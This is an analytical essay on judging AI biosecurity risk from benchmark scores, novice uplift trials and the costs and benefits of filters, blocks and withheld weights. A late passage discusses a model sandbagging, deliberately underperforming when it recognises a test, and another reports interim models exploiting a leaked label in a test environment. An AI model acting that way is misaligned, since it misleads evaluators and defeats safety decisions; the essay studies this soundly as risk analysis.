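Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

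This is a modest change after such a large surprise, but it's defensible. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the risk of an attack also depends on people's intentions and on what experts and states can do, none of which the trial measured.

If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% rather than 0.3%. If each outbreak killed 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's central estimate, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year. That is close to his 12,000, although he assumed half as much uplift in the laboratory and added help with planning an attack. So even a developer with a perfectly calibrated estimate of uplift would have to rely on judgment to estimate the size of the loss.

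The group did not expect to see such a result soon. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that the trial's estimate of the 2025 rate ran from 2.0% to 12.6%. The forecasters had already seen the trial's result and one another's earlier answers, so they could agree closely and still be wrong.

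### When a calibration stops applying

An existing calibration still works for a newer, higher-scoring model as long as the model gives correspondingly more uplift. It becomes unreliable when models with the same score give a different amount of uplift than they used to.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle badly written prompts better than earlier models do. This should help novices, but it will hardly affect scores on a test whose questions experts wrote carefully. A line fitted to 2025 models may therefore underestimate the uplift from a 2026 model with the same score.

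Practice and added tools can cause errors in the same direction. Hong and colleagues expect people to get better at getting help from models, and they point to newer biology-specific systems, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst case, or the effect of models combined with software that automates laboratory work. METR adds that outside developers may need months to build such tools, so a model's uplift can keep growing after its release while its written-protocol score stays the same.

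Leaked test questions cause the opposite error. If a model saw the answers during training, its score rises without any increase in uplift, so the line predicts too much uplift and a false positive becomes more likely. The developer can check for this by comparing the model's results on published and unpublished questions, but it has no equally quick check for more skilled users or future tools.

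Another problem is that nobody knows how a model's benefit to novices carries over to trained scientists. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. Scientists who already succeed 40% of the time would reach 80% if the doubling carries over, but only 45% if the gain of 5 percentage points does. Scientists may also gain less than either figure suggests because they already know most of what the model tells them, or more because they can spot its mistakes.

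### Whether experts matter more than novices

Some biosecurity writers think novice trials study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a more capable model will probably help them first. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for a year or more. Past cases also point towards trained people. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate degrees, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a scientist in American biodefence.

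A simple mathematical model partly supports this view. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treat a project as a chain of steps, attempted by a few powerful actors and very many weak ones. If the chain is long, the culprit is likely to be powerful, because weak actors almost always fail at some step. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If AI in effect removes steps for people with little training, the historical pattern may not last.

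The reply is mostly about numbers, and Righetti's estimates show how strong it is. The last two columns below give the product of his rounded figures for how many people there are, how many could make such a virus and how many would try, without excluding those the authorities would stop.

| Group | People | Could make the virus: now | With AI | Share of capable attempts: now | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
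| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 53% | 9% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 35% | 69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 21% |

On these figures, PhDs account for about half of the capable attempts today, which is consistent with the historical record. If AI doubled their success rate and helped nobody else, capable attempts would rise by about half. If it helped only the other two groups, by as much as Righetti assumes, capable attempts would rise more than tenfold. In his "with AI" figures, Righetti also doubles how often those two groups try. His model excludes state programmes and well-funded teams, and the "with AI" figures also exclude AI help in identifying viruses capable of causing an epidemic. Righetti estimates that such help could raise expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

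The strongest reason to study experts is therefore to get early warning, while novices are worth studying because they could add far more to the risk if models ever help them enough. A developer who has only a novice calibration can use it to judge the risk from novices, but a reassuring result doesn't justify removing safeguards meant for skilled users.

Expert trials are harder to run. METR notes that experts are difficult to recruit, that success in novel research is difficult to define and that dual-use work needs closer supervision. Experts also differ from one another much more than novices do. One way round this is for each expert to do one task with a model and a similar one without it, with half of them using the model first, so that researchers compare each person with themselves. The organisation behind the 2025 trial is interested in extending its method to PhD students and specialised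 biological tools, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

### Acting on a wide interval

An uplift interval of −8 to 28 points is still informative, because it implies a probability of dangerous uplift, 50% in the earlier example. The developer should compare that probability with the trigger.

A common shortcut is to treat a model as dangerous if the upper end of its 95% interval reaches the danger line. This means applying safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 2.5%, which is about right for a safeguard whose trigger is near 2.5% but much too cautious for a block whose trigger is 62.5%.

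Advisers may also disagree about the probability. Suppose five equally credible advisers put it at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 30%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 8%, and 8% is enough to justify the narrow filter. The mean is the right figure here because the adviser who said 30% may be right, and the median would be the same if that adviser had said 6%. Forecasting studies often publish medians, so a developer should ask for the individual estimates.

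The upper end of the probability range is a better guide when a decision can't be reversed and better evidence is on the way. Suppose that keeping a model's weights private costs society $100 million a year in lost benefits and averts $1 billion a year in harm if the model is dangerous, so the trigger is a 10% probability of danger. The developer thinks this probability is 2% if an old calibration still applies and 16% if it doesn't, and considers the two cases equally likely. The mean is 9%, just under the trigger, so publishing the weights now has an expected net benefit of $10 million a year.

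Now suppose that a trial will show in six months whether the probability is 2% or 16%. If it is 2%, the developer can publish the weights then, for a net benefit of $80 million a year. If it is 16%, the developer keeps them private. Waiting costs an expected $5 million and raises the average benefit afterwards from $10 million to $40 million a year. The developer should therefore wait, which is the same decision it would have reached by comparing 16% with the trigger.

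If the same model ran only on the company's own servers, the mean would be the right figure. The developer could leave off a safeguard with the same costs and benefits, then turn it on if the trial went badly. METR makes a similar distinction when it proposes trials after release. It thinks a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but not if the release is irreversible, the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

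Developers should also lean towards the upper end when they know a calibration errs low but not by how much. A line fitted to 2025 novices using ordinary chatbots probably underestimates what practised users with 2026 models and specialised tools could do. Correcting the estimate itself would be better, but until someone has the data to do so, its mean is probably too low.

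## High scores as a necessary but not sufficient sign of risk

Developers long managed without a calibration because they had a simpler argument. A model that can't plan or troubleshoot laboratory work on paper can't give dangerous uplift, so a high score on written protocols is necessary for danger. It isn't sufficient, because a model that can do both may still give no dangerous uplift.

If every dangerous model scores high, a model that scores low isn't dangerous, and the developer can release it without safeguards. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because harmless models can also do well on written questions. The more harmless models score high, the less a high score should raise the developer's suspicion.

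Real tests are less strict than this. The test in the earlier example gives high scores to 95% of dangerous models and 75% of harmless ones. If 100 of 2,000 models are dangerous, 5 dangerous models and 475 harmless ones would score low. A low score therefore lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 1%, while a high score raises it to only 6.25%. For a developer who started at 20%, a low score would lower the probability to just under 5%, low enough to leave the narrow filter off.

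### How strictly the condition has to hold

A low score is reassuring only if very few dangerous models score low. If 20% of them did, instead of 5%, a low score would reduce the probability that the model is dangerous only from 5% to 4%.

A dangerous model could score low if it helps people with something the test doesn't measure. In the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but struggled when a model had to analyse sequences and recommend materials. Cell culture was also the task that participants with models finished about six days sooner. So a model that is bad at finding errors may still be useful if it gives clear instructions. But saving six days on a routine task falls far short of dangerous uplift, and a project with many steps will usually need some troubleshooting.

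The choice of pass mark is a bigger problem. Developers usually compare models with experts, but a novice working alone has no expert to ask. A model that troubleshoots half as well as a virologist could still be by far the best source of advice available to that person. The expert baseline is a convenient pass mark, but nobody has shown that dangerous uplift starts there.

The 2025 trial offers some support for that line after the fact. Its models included one that had outscored most virologists, yet they did not give novices a very large uplift, so weaker models probably gave them little. This result doesn't show how much a weaker model could help a trained scientist.

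The same trial is the best evidence that a high score is not sufficient. AI systems that do the laboratory work themselves provide some further evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that tested such systems on designing, running and analysing experiments. Doing well on questions about the field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory, a result that novices' lack of manual skill can't explain.

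### What changed when models passed the experts

As long as models did worse than experts on biology tests, companies could use the results to help rule out risk. They could no longer do this once models beat the experts on most of the tests, as METR pointed out in February 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores far above the median expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests, which include the Virology Capabilities Test and tests of human pathogens, molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge.

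GPT-6 Astra still trails the experts on ProtocolQA, but it beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench, so it can evidently troubleshoot. A low score on one test is not very reassuring if the model has shown the same ability on another.

The next table shows how a test becomes less useful as harmless models improve. It assumes a 5% prior probability that a model is dangerous and a test on which 95% of dangerous models score high.

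| Harmless models that score high | Danger after a low score | Danger after a high score | Share of all models that score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 33% | 86% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 9% | 48% |
| 75% | 1% | 6.25% | 24% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the first row, the test clears most models, and the few it flags deserve a lot of attention. By the last row, the score makes no difference. So as models improve, developers get fewer reassuring results and learn less from worrying ones.

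Even the first row does not justify going without the filter if the possible loss is as large as Righetti's central estimate. At that estimate, the filter is justified once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about 0.06%. A low score would bring a 5% prior down that far only if no more than about one dangerous model in 100 scored low. Low scores would therefore have to rule out danger almost without exception before they could replace a cheap safeguard against a catastrophe.

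Researchers are writing harder questions to address this, but a dangerous model is more likely to fail a harder test. A model can help most novices without being able to answer questions that defeat most specialists. Suppose a very hard test flags 60% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. A low score then lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 2.9%, which is less reassuring than the 1% from the easier test. To rule models out, developers need to test an ability that a dangerous model must have and most harmless models still lack. Written biology questions no longer seem a good way to test for one.

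### Tests between paper and bench

Laboratory work requires noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, interpreting the evidence, and deciding what to try next. A written question does not test these abilities because it already includes the results of those steps. Newer tests leave more of the steps to the model.

OpenAI's BioBasicsBench tests how well models read raw evidence, using images and instrument readings from everyday experiments. OpenAI worked on it with Ligo, a biotechnology firm that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks when allowed to reason at length, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

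Some of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were basic. When it counted the bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it correctly saw two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony.

This test could add evidence about how useful a model would be to a novice who photographs a failed experiment because they can't describe it. A model that can't read the photograph will be much less useful to that person, however well it does on text. But BioBasicsBench may not stay difficult for long, since scores rose 23 points between two models.

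LabBench, built by the company Gamow Labs, tests how well agents decide what a real laboratory should do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria, and the other three met between 18% and 30%. Reilly and colleagues broke the results down by type of criterion. The agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

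The agents also tended to fail in the same places, with 182 of the 406 criteria met by none of them. To check whether the criteria were unreasonable, Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, and the model then got all five right.

The hints were rather generous. One told the model to rank first the experiment that could show whether a factor caused the effect or merely accompanied it. Most agents had already designed that experiment but ranked it second. With this hint, GPT-6 Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%. Each hinted task was run only once, and Gamow Labs sells this kind of data, so it benefits if laboratories believe that models need more of it.

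Even so, the hints affect how a developer should read a low score. If a model fails LabBench, that is some reassurance that it couldn't help a novice, who wouldn't know what hint to give. It is much less reassuring about a trained scientist, who might supply the hint without noticing. An ability the model needs to help a novice may therefore be unnecessary for helping a scientist.

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulations built mostly on real laboratory data. The agents had to design their own experiments, and the best model averaged below 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was to accept an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

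AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) comes closest to testing practical laboratory work. The organisers connected seven models to two automated laboratories, where machines carried out each model's proposals and returned the measurements. The tasks were harmless chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a target colour, and the models ran 4,079 real experiments.

Results were far worse on the real tasks than in simulation. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on the simulated optimisation tasks and 16.46 on the real ones. On the hardest mixing task, none of the 54 runs met the strict standard.

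In some runs, a hidden fault made the equipment start dispensing slightly wrong amounts, which tested the models' troubleshooting. Twelve of the 20 affected runs got back to the target. Gemini had the best optimisation score of any model but recovered in none of its three runs. In one run, Claude retested an old recipe and worked out that something had changed, but it kept mixing data from before and after the fault until the final round. A written troubleshooting question would have stated at the start that something was wrong.

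AISLE could help to test whether novices' lack of manual skill fully explains the gap between written scores and laboratory results. If it did, scores should hold up when machines do the handling, and they didn't. But most of the optimisation tasks allowed only 12 rounds of experiments, so the models had few results to learn from. GPT-5 had far more results when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected it to an automated laboratory. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for producing protein and cut the production cost by about 40%. AISLE's poor results are therefore mainly reassuring about people who can't run experiments on that scale.

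Nobody has compared any of these tests with uplift in a randomized trial, so their likelihood ratios are unknown.

However, even a mediocre intermediate test could be useful. Suppose one flags 75% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If a model has a 6.25% chance of being dangerous after scoring high on the written test, that chance would rise to 20% if the intermediate test flagged it and fall to about 2% if it didn't. The filter would clearly be justified in the first case but not in the second. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a generally capable model will tend to do well on both.

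### Acting, waiting, or acting and revising

The model that both tests flagged has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The developer can apply a safeguard now, wait for a bench trial, or apply it now and reconsider when the trial is finished. Suppose the trial takes half a year, costs $1.9 million and always gives the right answer. As before, either safeguard averts $800 million a year in expected harm if the model is dangerous. The filter costs $50 million a year and the block $500 million.

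Applying the filter for the whole year is worth 20% of $800 million minus $50 million, or $110 million.

If the trial comes first, there is no protection for six months. The developer then applies the filter only if the model turns out to be dangerous, which has a 20% chance of happening. Applying the filter in that case is worth $375 million over the remaining half-year, so the plan is worth $75 million, or about $73 million after paying for the trial.

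Applying the filter now and reviewing it later gives $55 million in the first half-year and the same $75 million in the second, for a total of $128 million after subtracting the cost of the trial.

| Value over one year, compared with doing nothing | Narrow filter | Broad block |
|---|---|---|
| Apply now, no trial | $110 million | −$340 million |
| Trial first, apply if dangerous | $73 million | $28 million |
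| Apply now, drop if the trial shows no danger | $128 million | −$142 million |

So the developer should apply the filter immediately and wait for the trial before applying the block.

The trial takes six months whatever the developer does in the meantime, so its results can't inform the decision about safeguards during those months. The ordinary trigger rule applies instead, and 20% is above the filter's trigger of 6.25% but below the block's 62.5%. A developer who waits for better evidence is choosing to leave the model unguarded for half a year, which is right for the block but costs $55 million for the filter.

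A developer can also combine the two. Suppose, as in the earlier variation, that the filter averts only $300 million of the harm and the block averts the full $800 million. The best plan is to apply the filter now, replace it with the block if the trial shows danger, and remove it if the trial doesn't. This plan is worth about $33 million. Reviewing the filter but never using the block is worth $28 million, as is waiting for the trial with no safeguard.

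These results depend on the illustrative loss of $1 billion a year. Under the published estimates, the chance of danger needed to trigger the block is at most 7%, so a 20% chance would justify applying even the block immediately.

The trial in the example is much better than any that exists. A trial the size of the 2025 one would have a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If dangerous uplift means tripling the odds, a non-significant result would lower the developer's estimate of the probability of dangerous uplift from 20% to 6.6%. That is still above the filter's trigger, so the developer would keep the filter whatever the trial found, and spending $1.9 million on the trial would not affect that decision.

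The trial would still be worth running for the block. A positive result would raise the probability of danger to about 78%, and the plan to wait would be worth about $10 million instead of $28 million. A trial of that size would detect a doubling of the odds 36% of the time. If dangerous uplift means an effect only that large, the plan would lose about $1 million, so a small trial can easily be worse value than no trial.

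If a trial takes half a year and starts when a model is released, the developer will usually have replaced the model before the results are reported. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship about two months after publishing the model's system card.

If a trial finds a model dangerous, its more capable successor probably is too, but the successor to a model found harmless may also be dangerous. A more capable successor therefore weakens the case for removing a filter after a trial finds no danger more than the case for adding a block after a trial finds danger.

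### Trials to check the tests

Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, which is too short for a serious trial. METR's proposal to check written tests with about two trials a year is meant to work within this limit. One variation is a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants as new models come out.

Such trials could partly restore the old way of ruling out risk. Suppose a large trial found no dangerous uplift from models that scored 60% on a written test. Developers could then use 60% as the threshold, in place of the experts' much lower score, and clear new models that scored below it. This threshold would have better evidence behind it than the expert baseline did. That evidence would still apply only to people like the trial's participants, and it would weaken as users got better at working with AI. Active Site calls its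 2025 result a "snapshot" and argues for ongoing laboratory measurement for much the same reason.

Cost is less of an obstacle to running trials than one might expect. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA (and is unrelated to Gamow Labs' LabBench). Written tests have the advantage that a developer can rerun them on every new model. But METR argues that if much of a test's value lay in showing that models don't beat experts, that value disappears within months. Replacing a $2.9 million test every six months costs $5.8 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for two trials.

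In the example, a decisive trial saves $20 million on the filter alone by showing when the model is harmless and the filter can be removed. That benefit is spread across everyone whose requests the filter would have obstructed, and no single company would collect it. This is one reason to favour METR's suggestion that AI companies pool the funding or that government AI safety institutes run the trials. METR thinks people who can organise such studies well are scarcer than funding. Someone has to pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit the participants, and read hundreds of pages of chat to find where a model gave bad advice.

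METR sets one date for a developer to start building safeguards and another for when those safeguards must work reliably. Classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only after a bad trial result will either delay its releases or leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

In the example, if the filter takes three months to build and the developer waits for the trial before starting, the developer can use it for only three months of the year. The value of waiting then falls from $73 million to about $36 million. Having the filter ready would therefore be worth roughly $37 million, even with an 80% chance that the developer will never need it.

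Early deployment also gives the developer time to find out which harmless requests a safeguard blocks. Anthropic, for example, refined Fable 5's blunt classifier after launch. METR also suggests deciding in advance which trial results would make safeguards necessary. This seems wise, because a company with a popular model on the market will easily find flaws in a trial with unwelcome results.

The plan assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a release, but METR accepts that this is not always possible, because some releases can't be recalled.

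Published weights are the clearest case. If a model runs on the company's own servers and has a 20% chance of being dangerous, leaving the filter off for half a year adds $80 million in expected harm, and the company can correct the mistake once it has the trial result. Once the weights are public, people can keep and run their own copies without the filter. If they do so for five years, the same 20% chance adds $800 million in expected harm, and the trial result comes too late to reduce it.

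Releasing a hosted model is only partly reversible. A filter added later can block new questions, but it can't remove a protocol that someone has already saved. This is a modest concern if each answer is useful only with follow-up help, but a serious one if a single good plan is most of what a person lacked. In the 2025 cloning results, many novices failed because they started with the wrong materials, which suggests that a plan can sometimes matter that much.

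A company that intends to publish a model's weights cannot apply safeguards now and revise them later. If the model scores high on the written test, the company has to either withhold the weights until the trial is finished or publish them and accept whatever risk the trial would have revealed.

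## Scores as a conservative upper bound

A developer that can't wait for a bench trial may hope to estimate the upper limit of the danger from the paper score alone. Doing an experiment seems harder than describing one, because a person who follows a model's advice needs the advice to be right and then has to do the physical work, which adds more ways to fail. On this reasoning, the paper score is an upper bound on the help a model can give at the bench. The bound is meant to be conservative, so that any error overstates the danger.

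This goes further than the claim that dangerous models score high, because it puts a number on the uplift. If *b* is the share of people who succeed without the model, *w* the share who succeed with it and *s* the paper score, the claim is

*w* − *b* ≤ *f*(*s*)

where *f* is a function that the developer has to choose and defend. The simplest choice is *f*(*s*) = *s*. A model that gives correct advice 5% of the time could then turn at most five failures in every 100 attempts into successes. If dangerous uplift starts at 10 percentage points, as in Righetti's scenario, the developer could clear that model without a trial.

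The bound must apply to uplift rather than the success rate, because people also succeed without a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA, but 55% of participants with only internet access succeeded at cell culture in the 2025 trial, which already exceeds a 41% limit on success.

### From one step to a whole project

Suppose a project has ten steps and the model's advice on each is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is about a 35% chance that all ten pieces of advice are right. If the person also has an 80% chance of carrying out each correct instruction, the project's chance of success falls below 4%.

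Errors may cluster, though, so the 35% is not an upper bound. Imagine 100 such projects in which the model gets every step right in 90 and every step wrong in the other ten. It is still right 90% of the time on each step, but 90% of the projects now have fully correct advice. That is the highest possible share, because the advice on the first step alone is wrong in ten projects. At the other extreme, if every project contains exactly one wrong step, the model could still score 90% with no project fully correct.

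Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misunderstands a technique will tend to get several steps of the same project wrong. A cautious developer therefore has to use the 90% figure. If the danger line is 10 points, a developer who assumes independent errors would clear any model that scores below about 79%, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The cautious developer would clear only models that score below 10%.

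Even treating scores as a conservative upper bound depends on several assumptions. The test must draw out the model's full ability, contain nothing harder than what a user needs to know, and cover every route to the outcome. Users must also be unable to correct the model's mistakes using other sources or get better advice after a failed attempt.

### How much ability the test drew out

*GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that OpenAI tests models at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". It later warns that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or new tools could draw out more. A test can establish only a lower bound, since a model that fails a problem might have solved it with a different prompt. "Upper bound" makes sense if it means the highest result among the settings OpenAI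 offers.

Refusals are the most obvious reason a score can be too low. On one hazardous computer-based task, SecureBio found that earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every request. Counting those refusals as failures would have set the upper bound at zero, but a version of GPT-6 Astra without biological safeguards scored 72.8%.

Developers can keep refusals from lowering scores by testing a version of the model that they haven't trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra on a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. That version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, where 1 would be perfect, so refusals don't seem to have lowered the ordinary version's score much.

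A more thorough approach is to train the model for the dangerous task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss before its weights were published, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, to make it as capable as they could. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High for biology, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. A score obtained this way is a much better basis for a bound than an ordinary score, because anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further. But it shows only how much one team could get out of the model, and someone with better data or later methods might get more.

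Published reports seldom contain enough detail to judge whether a score is a conservative upper bound. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would disprove its conclusions about the model's abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for promising elicitation methods such as fine-tuning without showing that they match the effort an attacker might make.

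The right amount of elicitation depends on which users the bound is meant to cover. Turner quotes an OpenAI exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra and found it weak at this. However, OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The finding is some reassurance about such users, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what the same experts could have got by using their expertise in the prompts.

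A model might also underperform deliberately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It leaves open the objection that a model aware of its situation could recognise a test and change its behaviour. It rates this objection as serious for the argument that the model lacks an ability, but inapplicable to the parts of the case that rely on controls. That seems right, since a filter on hazardous requests doesn't depend on the model's honesty in a test.

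Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model that holds back on 100 questions can hold back on 1,000. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, every harmless model scores low, and one dangerous model in ten scores low because the test fails to draw out its ability. A low score then leaves about a 0.5% chance of danger, however long the test is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a general limit on the confidence a clean benchmark result can support. A developer can calculate this limit before running the test.

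### Whether the questions are harder than the job

Virologists averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet people with their training do successful laboratory work for a living. Their scores were not an upper bound on what they could achieve in the laboratory.

The test's all-or-nothing marking explains part of the difference. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently, earns credit on only 33% of questions with five statements. A user who needs to know about just one of the statements would get the right answer 80% of the time.

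A test used as an upper bound should be easier than the real task, so that failing the test suggests limited ability at the task. OpenAI's human-protein test gives the model measurements for about half of the changes and asks it to predict the rest, which is a more constrained problem than designing something new. OpenAI therefore thinks that a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder task.

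A different protein test shows how badly a low score can mislead when read as an upper bound. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at picking out which of several similar proteins would bind to a target, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was also the first model to complete SecureBio's protein design task within the limits on time and computing power, so the zero doesn't mean that it can give no help with this kind of work.

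OpenAI has since retired the binding test, partly because some interim versions of the model used a label left in the test environment to infer how many correct answers to expect. Such a leak inflates scores, which would make them unreliable as calibrated estimates but not as upper bounds, since inflated scores only make the developer more cautious. Errors that make a score too low would undermine the bound.

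### Other routes and other sources

A test score is an average over many questions, but a user needs only one route that works. Suppose there are ten routes to the same outcome, and a model gives correct answers about one and wrong answers about the other nine. It scores 10% on a test that covers all ten equally, but a person who finds the one good route gets correct advice at every step. Among people who would otherwise all have failed, the success rate could rise by far more than 10 percentage points.

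OpenAI's threat model gives some support to using troubleshooting scores as an upper bound. It assumes that a novice pursuing a known threat would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. If so, a model that can't troubleshoot has limited value to that person, even if it can provide other information. For the Critical level, a workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders helped OpenAI identify a wider set of bottlenecks, including ideas, design, operational help and laboratory automation as well as wet-lab assistance. Troubleshooting scores don't limit how much a model could help with the bottlenecks other than wet-lab assistance.

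Leaving a factor out of a test can make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that the trial didn't capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials, or whether the plans would work. Lack of skill or materials would make real success less likely than the plans suggest, so a score that ignores them can still serve as an upper bound. But ignoring troubleshooting could make the score too low, because a model that writes a mediocre plan might still help the user repair it.

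In the same trial, one person in the Kimi K3 group earned about 85% of the group's combined score. An upper bound has to cover what the most successful member could get from the model, and the group's average would greatly understate that.

Other sources can also supply what a model doesn't know. Suppose textbooks explain nine of a project's ten steps well, and the model can explain only the tenth. The model scores 10%, but it could in principle raise the project's success rate from 0% to 100%.

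There is some evidence that people do combine sources in this way. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models beat the best model working alone on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models averaged 11%. On a test about human pathogens, these novices scored 41.3%, just above the models' average of 41.1%. On most of the tests, though, the best model working alone outperformed them. The novices had several models, the internet and plenty of time, whereas each model working alone got a single prompt with no worked examples. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the answers they got.

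These results show that people using models can outscore them, but a model's score may still be an upper bound on uplift. On the pathogen test, novices without models scored 10.4%, so the uplift was about 31 points, well below the models' score of 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the uplift would have exceeded the best model's score only if novices without models had scored below about 7%.

### What failed attempts add

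A written test usually marks one answer per question, but someone in a laboratory can report a failure to the model and ask again. The table shows the chance of completing ten steps if each new answer is as likely to be right as the first, the user notices every failure, and the physical work always succeeds.

| Chance that each answer is right | One attempt per step | Up to two attempts | Up to five attempts |
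|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 1% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 90% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 35% | 90.4% | over 99.9% |

With two attempts per step, the model that is right 90% of the time just exceeds its supposed limit of 90%. With five attempts per step, even the model that is right 40% of the time exceeds its limit of 40%.

The assumptions are generous, because a model may repeat the same mistake and a novice often can't tell which step went wrong. In the 2025 trial, very few people completed the core tasks despite unlimited attempts. But feedback helps in some settings. When trained staff returned their results to GPT-5, it found changes that made a cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. Even on written tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models improved over time on most tests, while those without models hardly improved.

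A developer could reduce this problem by giving the model several attempts with realistic feedback and using its final success rate as the score. That would raise the bound and make it safer to rely on, but the developer would be able to clear fewer models.

### Which decisions the bound supports

If all the assumptions held, a bound of 5 points would rule out an uplift of 10 points. With a bound of 90 points, the true uplift could still be 80 points, 2 points or zero, so the developer would have little reason to change its earlier estimate of the probability of danger. The bound can therefore support a decision not to apply a safeguard, but never by itself justify applying one.

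Frontier models now score too high for the bound to be very useful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the uplift in information as large and saturated, but uplift over the whole path to an attack as low and uncertain. It also finds that measured uplift has not risen steadily with each generation of models. It lists a 2024 model that scored about 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test beside a study that found no significant uplift. It lists a 2025 model that scored about 38% beside a 1.97-fold gain in the scores of protocols people wrote, and a 2026 model that scored about 52% beside uplift described only as "modest". The studies used different methods, so the pattern may have little to do with the models. But when scores rise from 30% to 52%, a bound equal to the score rises by 22 percentage points whether or not uplift grows.

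The bound is also less conservative than it sounds. When one of its assumptions fails, the score is too low a limit, and the developer may leave a dangerous model without safeguards. A safety margin would help, such as treating a score of 5% as a limit of 15 points, but choosing its size would require the bench results that the bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How a bound differs from an interval

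For a typical laboratory task, the 95% interval from Hong and colleagues ran up to a 2.62-fold gain in novices' success. It is tempting to treat 2.62 as the most that AI can help. (By coincidence, 2.62 is also the top of the separate interval for the direct comparison on the core tasks.)

An upper bound based on a written-protocol score needs no bench data, and it would hold for every user if its assumptions were true. The 2.62 limit comes from bench data and applies to the average effect for people and tasks like those in the trial. The analysis leaves a 2.5% probability that the true figure is higher. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would not correct a score-based bound whose assumptions are wrong.

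A ratio alone also does not show whether uplift is dangerous. If 12% of people succeed at a task without a model, as they did with virus production, a ratio of 2.62 raises the success rate to 31%, a gain of 19 points. If only 1% succeed without a model, the same ratio adds less than 2 points.

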